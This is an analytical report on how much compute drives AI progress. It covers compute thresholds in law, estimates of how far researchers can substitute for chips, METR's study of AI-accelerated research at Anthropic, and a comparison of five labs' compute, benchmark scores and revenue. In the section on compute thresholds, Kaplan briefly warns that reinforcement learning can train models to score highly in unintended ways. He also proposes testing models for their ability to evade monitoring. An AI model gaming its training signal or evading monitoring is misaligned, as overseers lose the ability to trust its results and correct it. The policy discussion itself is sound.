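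The timing matters because reinforcement learning was then changing how models improved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that pretraining and reasoning training yield different amounts of ability per unit of compute. The MIT team estimated the relation between compute and ability mostly from pretraining, so its estimate will be inaccurate when developers shift compute between the two.

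The choice of test probably contributes too. A larger pretrained model stores more facts, which helps on a multiple-choice test like MMLU-Pro. When the MIT team repeated the study with hard mathematics problems, the effect of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread among one developer's models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Both the MIT study and Kaplan's 10^26 figure count only the compute used to train individual models, but developers use most of their research compute for experiments. Even if algorithmic progress dominated, as Kaplan says, discovering the better algorithms could have taken a great deal of compute. The available figures are consistent with larger training runs driving much of the progress up to GPT-4.5 and better methods contributing more afterwards, with pretraining becoming important again at OpenAI in 2026. If that is what happened, a developer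 still needs compute, but the size of its largest training run is a poor measure of its competitive position.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that planned rules in the United States, the EU, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

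If most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold misses some of the most capable models in the world. If outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute are roughly right, the threshold covers that model, which is much weaker. McCandlish says Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, as IT之家 reports. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

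Better methods would soon make the lower threshold outdated too. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 15 months, or in 7 to 10 months at Scher's rates. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would also extend the rules to more developers and more models that pose little danger.

Pachocki's proposal to use loss avoids part of this problem, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. But loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also expects developers under such a limit to game the measure, or to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended. He would rather see finished models tested, including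 for their ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors placed inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

Compute thresholds do have a practical advantage over tests of ability. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, but nobody can test the model yet. Regulators could therefore still use a threshold to determine which developers have to notify them, then use tests to decide what happens next.

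Many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large data centres. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. At 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,900 H100s for 100 days.

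## Research evidence: whether compute limits the discovery of better methods

Even if better methods account for most recent progress, as Kaplan says, compute could still determine who makes that progress. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a laboratory with few chips may discover good methods more slowly. How much more slowly depends on how well extra people, or extra thought, can make up for a shortage of chips.

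### Researchers and chips

Suppose that researchers and chips are perfect complements, so that testing an idea always takes one researcher and 100 chips for a month. A laboratory with 60 researchers and 6,000 chips can run 60 tests a month. If it hires another 60 researchers but buys no chips, it can still run only 60, because the new researchers have no chips to use.

But the extra staff might partly replace chips by designing smaller experiments. If each test took one and a half researchers and 75 chips, the same 120 researchers and 6,000 chips would be enough for 80 tests.

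Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements. A standard formula combines research compute $K$ and researchers' labour $L$ into research effort $F$, with $\gamma$ as the weight on compute:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

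The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same, assuming equal weights.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0 (perfect complements) | no growth | no growth |

With σ at 0.5, effort can at most double, however many researchers the laboratory hires. A hundredfold increase in labour used to be unrealistic, but is less so now that AI models can do some of a researcher's work.

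### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. If $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute, then:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

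Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, σ must be high. The estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research compute by the compute it used for training to get the number of experiments it could run at close to full size. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

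A hypothetical example shows how the same history can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that wages double, the price of compute falls to a fifth of what it was, and a company uses 1,000 times as much compute for both research and training while its staff grows 3.2-fold.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
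| Amount per researcher | Rises about 300-fold | Falls to about a third |
| Implied σ | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |

Compute got cheaper, but models grew faster than prices fell, so a full-size experiment got much more expensive. The company barely cut back on experiments in response, which suggests that its researchers could not do without them.

The second result depends on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so if the true number rose or fell over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The ratio also looks doubtful, since by Denain and Wu's figures OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. Being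 wrong by the same factor every year would not harm the estimate, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the true ratio stayed constant.

The first version has better data, but its answer changes when the regression also includes training compute, and it should stay roughly the same. Both versions rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assume that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price, which was not true during the 2023 shortage. The study is more useful for explaining the disagreement, which is about whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, than for settling it. If they are, researchers can replace a good deal of compute. If they aren't, a laboratory needs more compute for research every time its models grow.

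### How much compute past innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he calculated the total number of operations used in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. Training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips,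 needed hardware about 600 times as fast as the transformer's.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. At the October 2026 rent of about $2.70 an hour each, eight H100s cost roughly $190,000 a year, probably less than one experienced researcher. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, which was inconvenient for him because he favours slowing AI down.

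The catalogue supports Sutskever's argument that important ideas can come from small experiments, and it is more systematic than his two examples. But it shares their weakness of including only ideas that worked. If one idea in twenty succeeds, a laboratory also needs compute to test the nineteen that fail. Barnett also left out later tests at larger scale, methods that closed laboratories never published, and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

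The computation needed for discovery is also rising. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, or $1.2 million to $5.6 million at the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university would find it difficult. If nineteen attempts of the same size failed for every one that succeeded, each success would cost $24 million to $112 million.

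Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable innovations need scale. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago distinguished methods that help models of any size from methods that help only large ones, and tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods of the first kind together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. According to the literature they reviewed, the transformer makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. Another method, multi-query attention, saves memory. It seemed unimportant in 2019, when its inventor tried it mainly on models too small to run short of memory.

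Josephson estimates that methods of the second kind account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but nearly all of that comes from the transformer and its descendants, and one exceptional invention can't establish a general rule. His team also ran its experiments at only one small size and relied on other people's work to judge what happens at larger sizes.

The transformer fits both Barnett's argument and Josephson's, since its inventors needed few chips but the field needed many more to see its value. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer said in 2025 that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at scale. A laboratory without enough chips can't tell those ideas from the ones that work well at scale.

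The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few laboratories can afford many full-size runs. Josephson answers that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of H100s. If he is right, the divide is between companies that can afford such medium-sized tests, including all the leading developers, and companies that can't.

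### What researchers said in 2022

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about compute in the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500 responses. Talent was rated very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project by 90% of respondents, and large amounts of compute by 52%. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

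Still, about 76% of the researchers had at least sometimes revised projects in the previous two years because they lacked compute. But 43% had never rejected a project for that reason, and researchers more often rejected or abandoned projects because they lacked data or people.

Two thirds of survey respondents were academics, and most of them weren't trying to build the world's best model. The answers therefore describe AI research in general much better than research at OpenAI or Google. Even in 2022, the heaviest users of compute worried most about not having enough, and CSET found that they were more likely to make compute their first spending priority. Frontier laboratories use much more compute than the typical respondent.

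Among respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress in the previous decade, and 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive progress, and 53% that better algorithms would. That forecast fits Kaplan's account of recent progress, but respondents weren't asked how much compute it would take to find those better algorithms.

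### Spending and rationing inside laboratories

OpenAI's budget shows how much one leading company is willing to pay for experiments. Final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024, according to an estimate based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending and $5 billion in total. Three years would make the total $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on that assumption. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

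OpenAI's spending on research compute was evidently growing, and was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI thinks the final training run for GPT-5, released that year, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

A company that spends billions on experiments must expect them to be worth the money. But the spending doesn't prove that the company needed that much to find the same methods, and OpenAI's total also includes synthetic training data and unreleased models.

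Expensive discovery may not give a lasting lead either. Followers can learn from publications, rumours or a rival's finished model, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. They should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending than of a leader's. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

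Google has an enormous stock of chips, but its researchers still compete for them. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and left to start a company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Hindustan Times also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated that long-term research got too little compute.

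These accounts come largely from unnamed people, and Shazeer may have had other reasons to leave. Competition for compute inside a company is also weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks. A team that doesn't pay for its chips will ask for more as long as extra chips are of any use, so teams would probably argue over compute even if the company had twice as much.

But the quarrels do show that a company can own a lot of compute while a particular researcher there gets little. A smaller laboratory that concentrates on a few projects may give each of them as much compute as Google would. And if researchers change employers to get more compute, as Shazeer may have done, a company that allocates it badly can also lose talent.

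### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider what would happen if growth in developers' compute slowed. They use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

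In their model, compute helps twice. Larger training runs make models better directly, and more experiments lead to better methods. If $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of training and experiment compute, then:

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = c\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

Here $c$ converts growth in effective compute into growth in the time horizon. The fraction $\lambda/\beta$ measures how strongly extra experiments improve methods, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

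OpenAI's projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. At that slower pace, AI would first complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because AI would reach 80% after more years of slow growth.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but use the same methods. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it can't test the link between experiments and better methods, because the methods don't change within a family.

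The main model assumes that compute limits the discovery of better methods. It treats experiment compute as the only input to discovery and leaves out researchers. Its estimate of the effects of a slowdown therefore depends on that assumption, which the model can't test.

An appendix adds research labour to the model, which weakens the result. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally to research, better methods and larger training runs contribute equally to progress, and all the inputs have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour growth stays the same, progress falls to about 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. If AI also doubles the growth of research labour, progress falls only to about 88% of its old rate.

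### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, whose researcher Joel Becker helped create the model, later had a chance to see whether AI was adding that much labour. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they estimated that the pace had doubled, but they called this estimate very uncertain and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

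METR had expected any large acceleration to be hard to achieve. Progress had depended on growing compute, and returns diminish, so other inputs would probably have to increase remarkably, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Yet METR was confident that the speedup was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

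METR attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. This is the best available evidence that research labour can speed up progress without faster growth in training compute. It counts against the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, although the two studies measure ability differently.

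It is much weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because AI models that do research run on chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that runs experiments from the compute that runs the AI models working on them, and notes that a shortage of either could hold research back. METR's statement covers only training compute. METR saw figures for what Anthropic spends on running AI agents, but the public can't tell how quickly that spending grew.

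In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress only doubled, which suggests that something still holds research back. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times the labour would raise research effort about 1.8-fold, and with 2.58 it would raise it more than fivefold. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, so they give little support to the lower elasticity, at which labour and compute are complements. Ability also depends on training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so total progress would lag behind research effort whatever the elasticity.

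AI may also need less compute for experiments if it reasons more about them. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments, required one version of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while an experiment ran. This version often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and decided what results would make it stop early. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval is wide (0.86 to 2.18), so there may have been no improvement. Its total costs were also 53% higher.

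METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if no shortage seriously slows progress, more chips might speed it up more than anything else Anthropic could buy.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of what it learned about bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to the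 same article, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on commercial grounds.

METR's measure has weaknesses too. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. But METR may also have underestimated how much further automation will add.

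Anthropic had not released the models behind the speedup, which matters for competition because rivals can rent the same chips but not those models. If the models do make research faster, a developer with a better model can find the next improvement sooner, and spare compute lets it run more copies. However, METR studied only Anthropic, so we can't tell from its report whether OpenAI or Google was speeding up just as much.

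## Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

If more compute gives a developer an advantage, the developers with the most compute should have the best models or the highest sales. Five companies are too few to test this statistically, but there is now enough evidence to judge a prediction that one of them made about another in April 2026.

### What each laboratory used

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the compute available at the end of 2025 to the five developers that had the most, and warned that the figures were more tentative than its usual data. The estimate for OpenAI, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, is the least tentative because OpenAI has published its capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumed that this capacity covered only the computers. If OpenAI was counting the power of whole sites, the estimate would be up to 30% lower, or as low as about 1.2 million.

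Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana and rented many more chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI puts its total at 1 million or more. xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, mostly in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis.

Google owned the most AI chips of any company, about 5 million H100-equivalents. That was three times as much as OpenAI used, though perhaps a million of them were not yet running. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with a median slightly below the amount OpenAI was renting. Meta owned 2.3 million, but outside estimates suggest that it used about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Its AI laboratory,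 Meta Superintelligence Labs, therefore probably had less compute than OpenAI.

### Rankings and revenue

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place with 59, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The table lists these scores with compute and revenue. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no comparable revenue figure because much of their revenue comes from other businesses.

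| Laboratory | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Owned by parent company | Index score, early November 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | – | 57 | $10bn |
| Google DeepMind | 1–2.5 million | about 5 million | 59 | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably less than OpenAI | 2.3 million | 50 | – |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | – | 58 | $17bn |
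| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | – | – | – |

Assuming Meta's laboratory had half of Meta's chips, the ranking by compute is OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI. The ranking by score is Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and, presumably, xAI, which led none of the nine tests. The two rankings agree to some extent, but 27 of the 120 possible rankings of five companies would match the compute ranking at least this well, measured by the sum of squared differences in rank. If DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, the match would be closer, and only 14 rankings would match at least as well. The data are therefore compatible with either a moderate effect of compute on model quality or no effect.

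The ranking also changes every few weeks and depends on the test. Later in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the same index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on SemiAnalysis's own benchmark of professional work but found it bad at software engineering.

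On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the week to 22 November. Meta was fourth, Anthropic had the next six places, and OpenAI had none in the top ten, according to IT之家. The gaps there are small, however. Gemini 4 Carbon was 21 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and on the Elo scale, which Arena borrows from chess, that means voters would prefer it only slightly more than half the time:

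$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-21/400}} \approx 53\%$$

Prices differ more, and the differences fit the compute estimates better. Completing one of the index's tasks cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5, about $7.76 with Gemini 4 Carbon and $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, three points below Opus 5.5, and cost $1.27 per task. A developer short of compute has a good reason to charge more, since a high price limits demand to what it can serve. More compute may therefore have helped OpenAI and Google offer similar quality at a lower price. But investors also subsidize OpenAI's low prices, because the company spends about two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

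### OpenAI's prediction about Anthropic

OpenAI sent investors its "Compute is the ballgame" memo on 8 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced a powerful new model called Mythos (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026)). Six days earlier, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had reported that demand for OpenAI's shares was weakening because of its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline.

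In the memo, according to Kim, OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It expected its own capacity to be in the low double digits in 2027 and to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI argued that the gap mattered because "compute is now a product constraint", meaning that a developer without enough would struggle to serve customers and improve its products. Quartz quotes the memo as saying that Anthropic's caution "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Kim agreed, and thought the extra capacity might give OpenAI much higher revenue than Anthropic.

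Epoch AI had published a very different forecast. Since each company reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because growth that fast usually slows.

When OpenAI sent the memo, the two companies were about level in revenue. Anthropic had announced two days earlier that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The figure would be $27 billion to $28 billion if Anthropic counted some partner sales the way OpenAI does. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $25 billion in February and had risen to only about $29 billion by the start of July. Anthropic had caught up while having, by OpenAI's estimate, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's computing capacity.

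### Outages and usage limits

OpenAI was right that Anthropic had too little compute. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew so fast that the company had to limit free use and raise some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Anthropic's services failed often in the spring of 2026. Second Thoughts reports that attempts to free up compute accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for over a month.

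These failures are the clearest evidence in the five cases that a shortage of compute harms a developer. They affected paying customers, and there is little doubt that a shortage caused them. Anthropic says in its updated prospectus that it has consistently had more demand than compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

The memo's other piece of evidence is weaker. OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic might have offered Mythos only to a few partner companies because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. But Mythos was also exceptionally good at finding security flaws, which is another reason to restrict it. Google later released Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, even though it had far more chips than Anthropic.

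Anthropic's shortage was partly a choice. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reported in November that only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. If the share was similar in the spring, moving five percentage points from research to customers would have increased its serving capacity by about a fifth. Anthropic evidently thought research was worth some lost sales and unhappy users. A developer with more compute would have faced a smaller trade-off between research and sales.

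OpenAI was also short of compute, despite its larger supply. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 megawatts while they waited for much larger ones, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026).

### Buying compute from competitors

Anthropic responded to its shortage by buying compute wherever it could, including from competitors. In late March 2026, its co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices to negotiate a lease, according to Hindustan Times. Musk had criticised Anthropic in public, but in May SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of compute, including all of Colossus 1. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $45 billion in all. The yearly price of $15 billion was more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

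By November the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, probably in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore take back a large part of Anthropic's compute within months, but it would risk losing much of its revenue. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, though neither company has announced a contract for it.

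Anthropic also asked Meta for chips. Dario Amodei called Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta debated the request before turning it down for the time being. Meta may have needed the chips or may not have wanted to help a competitor. The refusal did little to stop Anthropic, which had other suppliers.

According to its prospectus, Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and chips through 2045. This includes $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Together with SpaceX, these companies account for 44% of the total, and all four develop their own models. Amazon and Google also invested early in Anthropic, so they gain from its success as both investors and suppliers.

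Money could not solve the problem immediately. Anthropic wanted very large sites but has considered ones as small as 50 megawatts because they would be ready sooner. In upstate New York, the company building one of its data centres had to compete for electricians with the Buffalo Bills' new football stadium. The two companies asked the local union for travelling electricians from other areas, which made the project more expensive.

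Compute bought at short notice also cost more. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which was much more expensive than compute on multi-year ones. If the short-term contracts cost 13% more than multi-year ones would have, the extra cost would account for the whole loss. Anthropic's margins have so far been high enough to absorb this cost, since it would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion accounting charge for its programme to match donations.

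Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on how much compute leading developers can add. The order of events supports this, since Anthropic had a popular coding agent before it had enough capacity for its users, and the resulting sales and investment paid for more. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, call this cycle the "compute feedback loop". A company can enter it with either a good model or a large stock of chips.

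### The outcome by late 2026

OpenAI's forecast of Anthropic's capacity has held up well. People who know Anthropic's plans told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Both figures are in line with OpenAI's memo. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) gives higher figures of 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. The difference may depend on whether the figures count capacity in use or under contract.

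OpenAI probably still has more compute than Anthropic, but the gap in spending has narrowed. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending has grown only threefold a year. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 80% of what OpenAI planned to spend in an average quarter of that year. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, so the gap in computing power has narrowed less than the gap in spending.

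Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but took in more revenue in the third quarter, $17 billion compared with $10 billion. Anthropic's figure would be about $15.5 billion if it counted partner sales the way OpenAI does. Anthropic also gets much more revenue from each dollar of compute, as the next table shows. The table's 2025 figure for Anthropic uses the annual revenue in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, and its 2026 figure for OpenAI assumes that the company spent a quarter of its planned $50 billion in the third quarter.

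| | Revenue per dollar of compute, 2025 | Revenue per dollar of compute, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Anthropic | about $0.70 | $1.70 |

OpenAI's spending rose in the second half of the year, so its actual figure for the quarter may be lower. The companies also use compute differently, and OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people for free. Even so, a difference this large can outweigh a considerable lead in capacity.

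Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The published figures imply that revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, then by about 46% in the third. This might be the effect OpenAI predicted, slightly later than expected. But Anthropic's compute bill probably rose by around 65% in the third quarter, faster than revenue, based on the roughly $6 billion expected for the second. If compute had been the main limit on sales, revenue should have risen more when the company got more of it, though some of the extra spending went on higher prices and research.

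In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's run-rate revenue rose by 70% in the same quarter, which Greg Brockman credited to its new products. However, The Wall Street Journal reported that run-rate revenue was roughly flat over the next two months. At both companies, sales seem to have responded to the quality of the latest model at least as much as to capacity.

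Investors have also come to favour Anthropic. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Boom Can Raise Billions*. On 2 December it was worth $1,450 billion, less than people had expected before the listing. Dagens PS's *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* reports that OpenAI has lowered its target valuation for raising money from at least $1,400 billion to about $1,250 billion. OpenAI was having trouble selling its shares eight months after the memo presented compute as a reason to prefer them.

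### xAI's spare capacity

xAI probably had the least compute of the five companies, although its two huge data centres make it look like the clearest example of a company with plenty of compute and no leading model. Its weaker models are therefore what we would expect if more compute leads to better models.

The lease is better evidence than the ranking. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI used at the end of 2025. Renting out so much capacity suggests, as Second Thoughts argued, that something other than chips was holding xAI back. But SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it may have expected to replace the capacity it leased out.

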